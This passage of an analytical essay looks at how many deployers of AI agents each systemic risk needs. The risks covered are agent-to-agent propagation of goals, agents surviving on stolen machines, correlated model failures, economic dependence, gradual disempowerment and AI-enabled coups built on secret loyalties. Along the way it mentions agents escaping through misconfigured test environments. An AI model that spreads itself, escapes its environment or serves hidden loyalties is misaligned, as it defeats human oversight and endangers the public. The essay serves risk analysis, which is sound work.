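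These numbers don't give a value for R. The agents read a shared board, so a single post could reach hundreds of them, and participation grew partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. The agents were also far more alike than agents at different firms would be. The incident does suggest that goals can spread inside a single company if it runs enough connected agents.

An average for the whole economy can hide such clusters. If 80% of the agents in one community of hobbyists are vulnerable, R within that community is 3.2 in the example above, even if most firms use no agents. An outbreak there could infect nearly everyone in the group and then stop because the group lacks connections to anyone else. The OpenClaw agents that people left open to the internet could have formed such a cluster if enough of them had been in contact with each other.

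Agents that spread by breaking into ordinary computers are an exception, because their victims don't have to use agents. R for these agents depends on the number of weakly protected machines that can run a small model or connect to one elsewhere. Many such machines already exist, so this kind of outbreak could begin while adoption is low. Wider use of agents might even reduce the risk, if organisations used them to repair their systems.

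An agent that merely survives on a few stolen or rented machines is therefore a few-deployer risk. One that spreads from agent to agent is a mixed risk, because one deployer can release it but how far it spreads depends on how other people's agents are connected and protected. The adoption rate is a crude measure of those connections and protections. A million agents that read only their own firms' files would add almost nothing to R, while a few thousand that take instructions from strangers' messages and can send their own could be enough for an outbreak.

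## When do many deployers fail at the same time?

Agents at different firms can fail together without interacting, even if each firm is careful. A supplier they all use can have an outage, a shared model can make the same mistake at every firm that uses it, and similar agents can react in the same way to a single event. These causes differ in how many users they require and how closely the failures coincide.

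### Outages, shared mistakes and shared reactions

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on. The 80% figure is uncertain, because the report also says that nobody systematically tracks what share of agents rely on those three model suppliers.

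An outage stops every user at once, but it does serious harm only to those whose agents do essential work and who have no fallback. According to Trout and colleagues, most companies that build applications on these models keep a second supplier ready. Suppose each supplier is unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down for only about 53 minutes a year. But if both run on the same cloud service, and that service is down 0.2% of the time, both are down for at least 17 hours a year. A fallback can also fail because everyone needs it at the same time. If three suppliers each serve a third of the market and one goes down, the other two have to handle 50% more work.

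Shared mistakes don't have to happen at the same time. If 5,000 firms use a model that wrongly approves a certain kind of forged invoice, and each receives one such invoice a year, about 14 firms lose money every day, and their losses look like unrelated accidents. But a criminal who discovers the flaw could send the invoice to all 5,000 firms in one night. An update can also make a flaw appear everywhere at once. In 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many people found that it flattered users and reinforced their delusions.

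Shared reactions require agents that operate in the same market or other shared environment and account for enough of the activity there to affect it. The agents can use different models from different suppliers, but they must respond alike, as the trading algorithms did in the flash crash of 2010, and each response must change the conditions the others face.

| Route | Users needed | Timing |
|---|---|---|
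| Outage | Enough users doing essential work without a fallback | All at once, until the service returns |
| Shared mistake | Enough users giving the model the same kind of task | Spread over months, unless an update or an attacker triggers the mistake everywhere |
| Shared reaction | Agents with a large share of the activity in one market | Minutes to days |

### Algorithmic monoculture

A region that plants only one variety of a crop can lose its whole harvest to one disease. Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for the similar situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled this mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) and showed that a monoculture can do damage even without a shock comparable to a crop disease. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, convergence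 on one algorithm "can reduce the overall quality of the decisions being made", even when the algorithm is more accurate for each user in isolation.

In a simplified example, an excellent candidate applies to two firms. Each firm's recruiter has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her, and the recruiters' errors are independent, so both reject her 4% of the time. Either firm could halve its error rate to 10% by switching to an algorithm. But if both switch to the same algorithm, it makes the same decision for both, so the chance that both reject her rises from 4% to 10%.

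Later work disputes how much this matters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the total loss in broadly this kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Raghavan himself now criticizes some of the stronger claims. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), he and Hedden warn against relying on a quick analogy with agriculture and doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that some people will be shut out everywhere.

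These replies are reasonable for hiring, where a firm that misses the best candidate usually hires another good one. They are less reassuring about agents that can delete data or make payments, because one firm's loss doesn't reduce another's, so the losses add up.

### The effective number of independent systems

Suppose N systems estimate the same quantity. Each system's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two systems have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

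σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

With M independent systems, it would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent systems that would be as good as the N correlated ones:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For ten systems (N = 10), the effective number M falls from 10 when r is 0 to 1 when r is 1. At r = 0.68, M is 10 / 7.12, or about 1.4. Adding more systems hardly helps, because M can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.47 at this value of r.

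Averaging protects people only when somebody compares the systems' answers, for example by asking ten agents whether a payment looks fraudulent and following the majority. If the ten agents are copies of one model, the majority is barely more reliable than a single copy. But every additional firm that uses the model puts more money, data or equipment at risk from the same mistake.

The same formula describes how well a group of firms can share risk. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an agent's mistake in a given year. On average, ten firms have a loss each year. Correlation between the losses doesn't change that average, but it greatly affects how much the number varies from year to year.

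| Correlation between firms' losses | Effective number of independent firms | Standard deviation of the number of losses in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 63 |
| 0.68 | 1.5 | 82 |
| 1 | 1 | 99 |

For a given average number of losses, correlation makes the first event later and much larger. If the 1,000 firms fail independently, the expected wait for the first loss is about five weeks, and a year with more than 20 losses would be very rare. If they always fail together, the expected wait is roughly 100 years. There are no losses in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year every firm loses money, for a total of $1 billion.

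### Do copies of one model make the same mistakes?

The figure of 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). In a prediction market, people bet on what is true, and the price reflects their combined judgement. The researchers built artificial markets in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, started with $100 each and bet on 50 questions. The questions came from a test about common misconceptions, and each had one correct and one incorrect answer.

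The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70. The market of ten copies chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. That difference is within the margin of error, so the safest interpretation is that ten copies were no better than one. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies all scored between 66% and 70%.

Begin and colleagues then compared small models from four developers. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models, so mixing models helped. But ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.5.

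Part of the similarity seems to come from *preference optimisation*, a training stage that steers a model towards answers people prefer. After this stage, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. If this also holds for larger models, preference optimisation makes copies of a model more likely to fail together.

The markets used only questions with two possible answers, and questions about misconceptions may be unusually likely to fool every copy. The test was also very different from ordinary business, because the copies all answered the same question, while agents at different firms do different tasks on different days. Nobody has measured the correlation between those firms' yearly losses, which could be far below 0.68.

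### Do different suppliers provide real diversity?

A firm worried about shared mistakes might choose a less common supplier, or use one company's model to check another's. How much this helps depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using three collections of answers. In one, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In another, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, and pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. In both collections, models from the same company agreed somewhat more often. More accurate models also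 made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Some of this agreement would arise between any two competent test-takers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They gave 38 models ten sets of benchmark questions and used the other models' wrong answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Shared failure still averaged well above 0, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance.

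They also looked for a way to pick models that fail differently. They took the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts and measured how much better a program could compress two models' texts together than separately, which reveals patterns the texts share. Shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing had the most in common by this measure and 0.086 for those with the least. Similarity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference. The method could help someone choose a backup model, but the relationship is fairly weak, and even the most dissimilar pairs failed together more often than they would by chance.

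The third collection that Kim and colleagues used shows how shared errors might affect people. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers then simulated up to 20 firms with the same vacancy, each of which picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants were rejected by all 20 firms, compared with 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been independent. The 20% does not measure error, because careful human recruiters might also have rejected many of these applicants as unsuited to the job.

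Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so the three models together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation probably overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and an event nobody could have foreseen pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. He found no clear sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, though his test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated.

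These experiments suggest that a second supplier protects well against outages but less well against mistakes. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked an answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A firm that uses a second model to approve its agent's actions therefore has less protection than it would from two independent checks.

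### When similar agents react to the same news

Whether similar behaviour is harmful depends on whether the agents are right. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market for a single asset whose true value they controlled. Some of the traders were agents running on the same language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. When the agents had sound information, increasing their share of the traders kept the price closer to the true value.

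The researchers then showed every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. This time, the price moved further from the true value as the agents' share grew. When agents did all the trading, the average error was five to seven times the baseline. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment shows what happens when every agent sees misinformation and acts on it, but not how often that would happen.

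A separate test compared how seven models traded in 64 scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's behaviour that sensibly responded to the gap between price and value, then compared what was left. More capable models had more similar leftover behaviour, and averaging any number of models could remove only about half of the variance in a single model's leftover behaviour. Sharing a supplier made no significant difference to how alike two models were, but with only 21 pairs, the test could have missed a modest effect.

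Agents may also be bad at acting differently from others when they would benefit from doing so, as in a market panic. In the coordination games in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models did much better than people when the players had to choose the same action, and much worse when they had to choose different ones.

If greater capability makes agents more alike, they could become more likely to fail together even if adoption stays the same. The evidence that capability has this effect is better for test questions, where Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models, than for markets.

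### A small share of users in critical positions

Correlated failure was provisionally classified as a many-deployer risk on the assumption that it requires most of a sector to use agents. A well-known recent technology failure contradicts this, although it did not involve AI agents.

On 18 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers that ran its software. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that the update halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, and that the effects continued into the following week. The airline Delta, which was seeking damages, put its losses from cancelled flights at more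 than $500 million, according to Fortune (2024).

Microsoft says the outage had a large effect, despite the small share of computers affected, because CrowdStrike's customers include organisations that run many critical services. A survey of typical computer users in June 2024 would have found that almost none of them had the software, and would have given no warning of the outage.

The two-part test does not classify this outage neatly. Stopping the most permissive 1% of users would not have prevented it, since the affected organisations had bought extra security software and were probably more careful than average. The outage also happened even though the typical user did not use the software. Correlated failure can therefore happen without either the most permissive users or typical users, because the users who matter fall between these groups. They are careful organisations that adopt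 early and that many other people rely on.

To estimate this risk, one has to weight each user by how much harm its failure would do. Let c₁ be the harm, to user 1 and everyone who depends on it, if its agents fail for a day. Let x₁ be 1 if user 1 relies on a particular supplier without a working fallback, and 0 if it doesn't. The harm from one bad day at that supplier is then roughly

C = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

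Suppose a country has 1,000 firms. Ten of them run payments, hospitals and power, and a one-day failure at any of the ten would cost $50 million. A one-day failure at any of the other 990 would cost $100,000.

| Who relies on the supplier | Adoption rate | Harm from one bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ten critical firms | 1% | $500 million |
| Only the other 990 | 99% | $99 million |
| All 1,000 | 100% | $599 million |

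Adoption of 1% is five times as dangerous as adoption of 99% in this example. The sum may understate the harm at critical firms. If one payment company fails, shops can switch to another, but not if all of them fail together.

The comparison with CrowdStrike has limits. Its software was already essential to the machines it ran on, whereas many firms could still do their agents' work by hand, though they may lose that ability as they come to depend on agents. An agent supplier can also restore its service centrally, while some CrowdStrike customers had to repair machines manually. But a shared mistake that deleted data would be harder to reverse than an outage.

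### What insurers and regulators say

Insurers care about correlated failures because their business depends on customers not all making claims in the same year. Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, says in Reinsurance News that insurance traditionally relies on "uncorrelated, diversifiable risk pools". Tom's Hardware reports his view that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a failure at a supplier that caused a thousand losses at once.

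Some insurers have responded by limiting what they cover. Trout and colleagues, who include Kalinich and staff of several insurers, write that insurers exclude large outages at model suppliers and cap policies at tens of millions of dollars. AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use the AI exclusions it had proposed, but wanted to have the option. Trout and colleagues also describe a worst case in which about $100 billion of direct damage leads to several trillion dollars of lost output, partly because insurers suddenly withdraw cover. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that this is a scenario and not a forecast.

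The report's lead author works for a company that insures AI agents and sells a safety standard for them, so he has a financial interest in the subject. The exclusions are somewhat better evidence of what insurers believe, since an insurer that refuses to cover a risk gives up the premiums. But insurers may be excluding the risk only because they can't estimate it, not because they think it is high.

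Regulators face a related difficulty because the firms they supervise don't control the models those firms use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Mills Review, a 2026 review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which warns of "a potential gap" between the outcomes of AI decisions and the regulator's ability to identify who is responsible. If the same model misjudges the same customers at 50 banks, each bank can check its own decisions, but none can repair the model. Reed and colleagues therefore want regulation to cover suppliers as well. They also argue that regulators can no longer manage risk by supervising firms after the event, which is especially plausible for failures that reach every bank in one day.

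*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly argues that a bank can test each of its agents in isolation, find them all acceptable, and still face more risk than it can tolerate if they share a model and fail together. Trout and colleagues want the Bank of England and its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, to develop detailed scenarios for such failures, and note that a UK parliamentary committee has made similar calls. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) add that some failures arise between agents at different organisations, where no single organisation's controls can reach them.

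### Has a large correlated failure of agents happened?

As of July 2026, Trout and colleagues knew of no major loss from a weakness common to many agents. Researchers had demonstrated attacks that could work on nearly all models, and instructions that spread from agent to agent, but none of these had persisted outside tests. One flaw affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce and could have exposed customers' data. Security researchers, not criminals, found most of the known flaws of this kind. Suppliers also replace their models every few months, which removes some flaws before anyone exploits them.

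In a smaller correlated failure, agents from Google, Meta and Anthropic all reached the internet through misconfigured test environments from the same outside firm. OpenAI was running all the agents in the attack on Hugging Face, so that attack doesn't count as a correlated failure.

The absence of a large case is weak evidence that the risk is small. If the chance of one were 10% a year, there would still be an 81% chance of seeing none in two years. Those two years would also be a poor guide to later ones if hospitals, payment companies and power grids were only beginning to hand essential work to agents.

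## How much adoption do economic dependence and gradual disempowerment need?

Economic dependence begins when people can no longer take back the work they have handed to agents. A hospital or payment company that has only just handed work over still employs people who remember how to do it. If the agents stop, those people can take over, though slowly and with some mistakes.

### How use becomes dependence

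Suppose a lender has 200 loan officers who each decide 50 applications a day, or 10,000 in total. At first, agents take over the routine cases and the officers check the agents' decisions. At that point, the officers could go back to deciding every application themselves the next day.

The lender then stops replacing officers who leave, until only 20 remain to deal with unusual cases. Most of the skill leaves with the others, and those who stay get less practice. Some evidence of this comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28% of the time before its introduction and 22% of the time afterwards. The two groups of patients were different, so AI may not explain the whole decline.

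Skills can also disappear before agents take over the work. If people expect machines to do a job soon, students don't train for it and firms don't pay to teach it, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls "anticipatory disinvestment". The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary.

Next, the lender rebuilds its work around the agents. It promises customers an answer within a minute, drops its paper forms and stores its records in a format that only software can read easily. Now even 200 experienced officers would need time to become useful.

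Finally, a firm loses its outside fallback. If a lender's agents fail while other lenders still employ loan officers, it can hire some of those officers, or its customers can borrow elsewhere. Neither is possible once every lender has cut its staff. One firm can go through all the earlier changes alone, but this one depends on its competitors, which is the main reason to expect economic dependence to need many deployers.

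Suppose the country has ten such lenders, and each one that adopts agents cuts its officers from 200 to 20. If all the agents stop at once, every remaining officer can handle 60 applications a day instead of 50, and can do so for any lender.

| Lenders that have replaced staff with agents | Officers left in the country | Share of applications they can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,820 | All |
| 2 | 1,640 | 98% |
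| 5 | 1,100 | 66% |
| 10 | 200 | 12% |

The lending shortage starts when only a fifth of lenders have adopted agents, so it can happen without the typical lender adopting them. But the shortage is trivial at that point, and lending nearly stops only if almost all lenders adopt agents.

The harm also depends on time. Work has become dependent on agents if people would need longer to take it over than the work can wait. Card payments can wait for minutes or hours, loan approvals perhaps for weeks, and annual accounts for months. If training a loan officer takes six months, a bank can't get through three weeks without agents by hiring beginners.

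### Why counting users doesn't measure dependence

A survey that counts users doesn't show whether these ten lenders use agents to draft letters or to decide loans. A more useful survey would measure how much essential work agents do without a person, how many people could still do that work, and how soon they could start. For whole countries, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems.

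Surveys suggest that most use is still shallow. Tata Consultancy Services' *TCS Global Study Identifies Critical Gaps in AI Adoption among Retailers* (2026) reports that only 24% of the more than 800 senior retail executives surveyed were using AI to make decisions autonomously, and 85% had not begun planning or implementing systems in which several agents work together.

The same consultancy also surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries and 12 industries. Sostav, a Russian trade publication, reports that 10% of organisations let agents make decisions in several business functions without human approval. Only 7% had a company-wide plan for continuing to operate while changing AI supplier, although 90% of respondents said being able to use different models and suppliers mattered when they invested. Between 3% and 10% of organisations therefore gave agents this much independence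 without such a plan, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports that 71% of 1,000 executives surveyed by IBM and Oxford Economics in early 2026 said it would be difficult to switch their main AI supplier or model. IBM and Tata Consultancy Services both sell help with such problems, so they have an interest in publicising them.

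Being tied to one supplier is also different from being unable to work without agents. A lender with one supplier and 200 loan officers can go back to deciding loans by hand, but one with three interchangeable suppliers and no loan officers can't, even though it would look better prepared in both surveys. The companies in IBM's survey had experienced an average of six AI-related disruptions in two years and were evidently still in business. That suggests they could manage without the affected systems for a while, though the survey couldn't include companies that had failed.

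### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Withdrawals are a more direct test of dependence than surveys. In an unusual case in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and cited national security. Anthropic understood that the government knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it considered the finding minor.

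The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time. So it switched both models off for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Customers could easily fall back on Anthropic's other models, which kept working. The Estonian technology site am.ee reports in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* ("The US orders Anthropic to keep foreigners away from its best AI models") that new sessions moved to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8. Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, and software that requested the model by name stopped working until someone changed it.

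This was a poor test of economic dependence, because no company could have dismissed staff or reorganized around a model in three days. A real test would require firms that had relied on agents for years to lose all of them for weeks, which has not happened.

The suspension came without warning and lasted nearly three weeks, which does show that a withdrawal can be harder to prepare for than an ordinary outage. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) ("The US lifts the restrictions on the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models") that using several cloud services doesn't protect a company from an order aimed at the model's supplier. A second American supplier wouldn't help either if an order covered all the leading American models. Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines would be safer. In the survey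 that Sostav reports, 46% of companies already used open-source models for some tasks.

A single government caused this withdrawal. So although an economy becomes dependent on agents only when many firms adopt them, one decision could then trigger the harm. Dependence could also make such decisions impossible. If Fable 5 had been running hospitals and payrolls for years, the government might not have dared to suspend it, however dangerous the model turned out to be.

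### The argument for gradual disempowerment

People could lose influence by losing the ability to switch agents off, but Kulveit and colleagues make a much broader argument. They start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do, despite their faults. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things. Kulveit and colleagues think a more important reason may be that none of these systems has ever been able to function without people.

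Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Culture also depends on people to sustain it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage it could do.

States need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and a willing army. They say that states that get most of their income from oil or similar sources need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

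If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, these systems will no longer need people. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, workers moved to others, but AI might eventually replace people in nearly all mental work, leaving them no other work to move to. Firms that insist on human decisions would lose business to firms that don't. Wages would shrink as a share of income, so consumers would have less influence over what firms produce.

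This could be hard to see coming. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow in the early years of automation and then collapse before it is complete, so rising wages would not mean that workers were safe.

The last part of the argument is that the three systems might fail to correct one another. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs. This solves the immediate problem, but citizens now depend on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes, so they have less influence over it. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. All of this could happen without any AI system plotting against people, even if each one does exactly what its owner asks.

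In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have little say in society's direction. In the more extreme one, automated businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

The historical comparisons make parts of this argument plausible, especially the part about states. But the argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how likely the outcome is. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence is "critically compromised" as a question for future research, so nobody can yet give an adoption rate at which disempowerment begins.

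### Which steps need most of the economy?

The argument combines several kinds of substitution, and they need very different numbers of deployers.

| Step | What AI has to replace | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Workers lose their wages and bargaining power | Most of the jobs they could move to | Firms across the economy |
| Consumers lose influence over what firms produce | Most paid work, unless people have other income | Firms across the economy |
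| The state no longer needs citizens' taxes | Enough work to provide most taxable income | Possibly a few very profitable companies |
| Culture no longer depends on people | Much of what people read, watch and talk to | A few suppliers with a great many users |
| Soldiers and officials can no longer refuse orders | The state's own staff | One government |

The first two steps require agents to replace workers across a wide range of jobs, because displaced workers can change jobs. If agents could do only half of all jobs, the people they displaced would compete for the other half. Wages there might fall, but employers would still need people, and strikes would still hurt employers.

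The tax step needs less adoption. An oil industry can finance a government while employing few people, even if everyone else does ordinary jobs. A handful of AI companies could have a similar effect if their profits were large enough. But those profits have to come from customers, so the companies could hardly finance a whole state if few firms or people paid for AI.

Keeping part of the economy separate also gets harder as agents spread. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers partly sealing off the markets in which agents trade with each other, so that a crash there does less damage elsewhere. How well this works depends on the share of economic activity that goes through those markets, and no single actor controls how closely they connect to the rest of the economy. A country would therefore find separation much easier if agents handled 2% of trade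 than if they handled 50%.

### Would people push back?

Many people's first objection to the argument is that the public would notice what was happening and stop it. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) develops this objection in detail. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh in her accumulative scenario, describe how harms reinforce each other but leave out the social mechanisms that could slow or reverse them. In these accounts, he says, people only watch as society moves towards catastrophe.

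Jedlička expects conflict instead. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand protection from AI. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were. He also thinks countries will diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions. The expectation of powerful AI might even provoke a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops before powerful AI arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

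This is a good objection to the idea that the whole world would slide smoothly into disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes on AI and norms that favour human influence, but they mostly recommend these measures without asking when societies would adopt them unprompted.

Jedlička is less convincing on whether resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike also works only if the employer needs the strikers. Screenwriters could stop production in 2023 because studios couldn't make their shows without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of leverage. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while firms still need workers. But if wages are still rising then, fewer people will see a reason to resist.

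Jedlička adds that many people would come to depend on AI companies for their living and would defend them, so opposition might weaken as adoption grows. He also accepts that the gradual scenarios could unfold for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them, and that failed unrest could strengthen those in power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if some countries limit AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have lost the most influence. That's a serious worry if the powerful countries use their advantage to coerce the others. But many small economies keep their independence today, and a country could grow more slowly than others without its citizens losing control of their government.

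Firms might also correct course without any political conflict, by keeping enough staff to survive a withdrawal of the agents. Suppose the lender's 180 departing officers each cost $60,000 a year, so that keeping them all in reserve would cost $10.8 million a year. If the agents stopped, these officers could process 9,000 applications a day at the normal rate. At a profit of $200 per application, they would save the lender $1.8 million a day.

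The reserve pays for itself only if the lender expects to lose its agents for at least six days a year. If a withdrawal as long as Fable 5's (19 days) happened once a decade, the lender would lose its agents for an average of 1.9 days a year, and the reserve would save only about $3.4 million. Considering only its own profits, the lender would be right to let the officers go.

If its competitors had also dismissed their officers, the lender with a reserve could charge more during a withdrawal. This gives it a real incentive to keep some staff, of the kind critics have in mind. But in the example, profit per application would have to more than triple to cover the cost of keeping them. The lender's profit also doesn't reflect the harm to borrowers and to everyone who relies on their spending. A regulator could require a reserve, much as banks must hold capital against losses, but it would need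 to act before the experienced staff had gone.

### A minority of large firms could be enough

The number of firms that adopt agents matters less than their size. According to US Census Bureau data, only about 0.3% of American firms with employees have 500 or more, but these firms employ slightly more than half of private-sector workers. If they all handed 60% of their work to agents and the other 99.7% of firms used none, agents would do about 30% of private-sector work, the level at which the earlier illustration assumed that dependence begins.

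Economic dependence doesn't require the typical firm to adopt agents. A shop that uses none might still be unable to trade if its bank, wholesaler and delivery company all relied on agents and stopped operating when those agents failed.

However, dependence still requires agents to do a large share of the work, and in this example about 20,000 firms do that work. If the most permissive 1% of them, about 200 firms, gave up agents, the amount of work agents do would hardly change unless those firms included the very largest. Economic dependence remains a many-deployer risk, except where a few companies control an essential service, as in the earlier card-payment example. But "many" has to refer to the amount of essential work that agents do. Weighting the adoption rate by employment corrects for firm size but not for how much of its work each firm gives to agents.

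Adoption by large firms alone would be less likely to make workers powerless than to create economic dependence, because nearly half of private-sector jobs would still be at smaller firms that needed people. But larger competitors with lower costs could force those firms to adopt agents or close. Where agents couldn't yet do the work, though, employees of smaller firms would keep some bargaining power. The loss of workers' economic influence therefore requires many deployers even more clearly than dependence does.

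### A government that no longer needs people's consent

Soldiers and officials are a different case, because one government employs them all. Even totalitarian states have needed people to run their security forces, and Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways these people restrain their rulers. A government that treats the population too badly risks losing the support of the police and soldiers who come from it, and individuals can refuse particular orders.

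In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without the cooperation that coups have required until now. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI developer could build secret loyalties into systems that the government later uses. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

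Suppose any one of ten commanders can stop an illegal order by refusing it, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 89%. If the government replaces seven of the commanders with systems that always obey, that chance falls to 49%, and if it replaces all ten, it falls to zero. Real commanders watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. But the example shows how a government could weaken this check gradually, with each replacement looking like an ordinary efficiency measure.

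None of this requires private firms to adopt agents, so statistics on business adoption would give no warning. A more useful measure would be how many people still have to cooperate before a government can use force. Safeguards could also focus on a few places. A law could require human commanders to make certain decisions, and developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them.

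The main obstacle for now is that no country has an army that can operate without soldiers. Developing one might require a large AI industry with many paying customers. Commanders would also have time to object before the government replaced them.

Such a government could take power more easily than it could ignore its population for good. It would still need people to grow food, run power stations and pay taxes, so the threat of a general strike would give it one last reason to listen to them until machines had taken over most of this work too. Soldiers and officials could therefore lose their power to refuse through the choices of a few deployers, but a lasting loss of human influence over both the state and the economy would still require machines to replace people widely.

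The two also affect each other, so the order of events matters. Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues assume too readily that an AI-equipped security force would hold back a revolution. Whether such a force could do so depends largely on how far one government has automated its police and army. If it automates them early, while most firms still employ people, citizens might lose their best means of reversing changes in the economy.

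## What does each kind of risk imply about when it will arrive?

The date of a few-deployer risk is a sum of delays. Somebody has to build an agent that can do the damage, and the agent has to reach a person or firm that is permissive or wants to do harm. After that, there is a wait until something goes wrong:

date of the first serious case = date the capability exists + delay in access + 1/λ

Here λ is the hazard rate, added up over all the deployers who now have such an agent, and 1/λ is the expected wait.

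A many-deployer risk arrives only when several conditions hold together. Economic dependence requires that agents are widely used, that they do essential work, and that people can no longer take that work back. The risk arrives when the last condition is met, so meeting the others sooner doesn't change the date.

### Dating the first accident or attack

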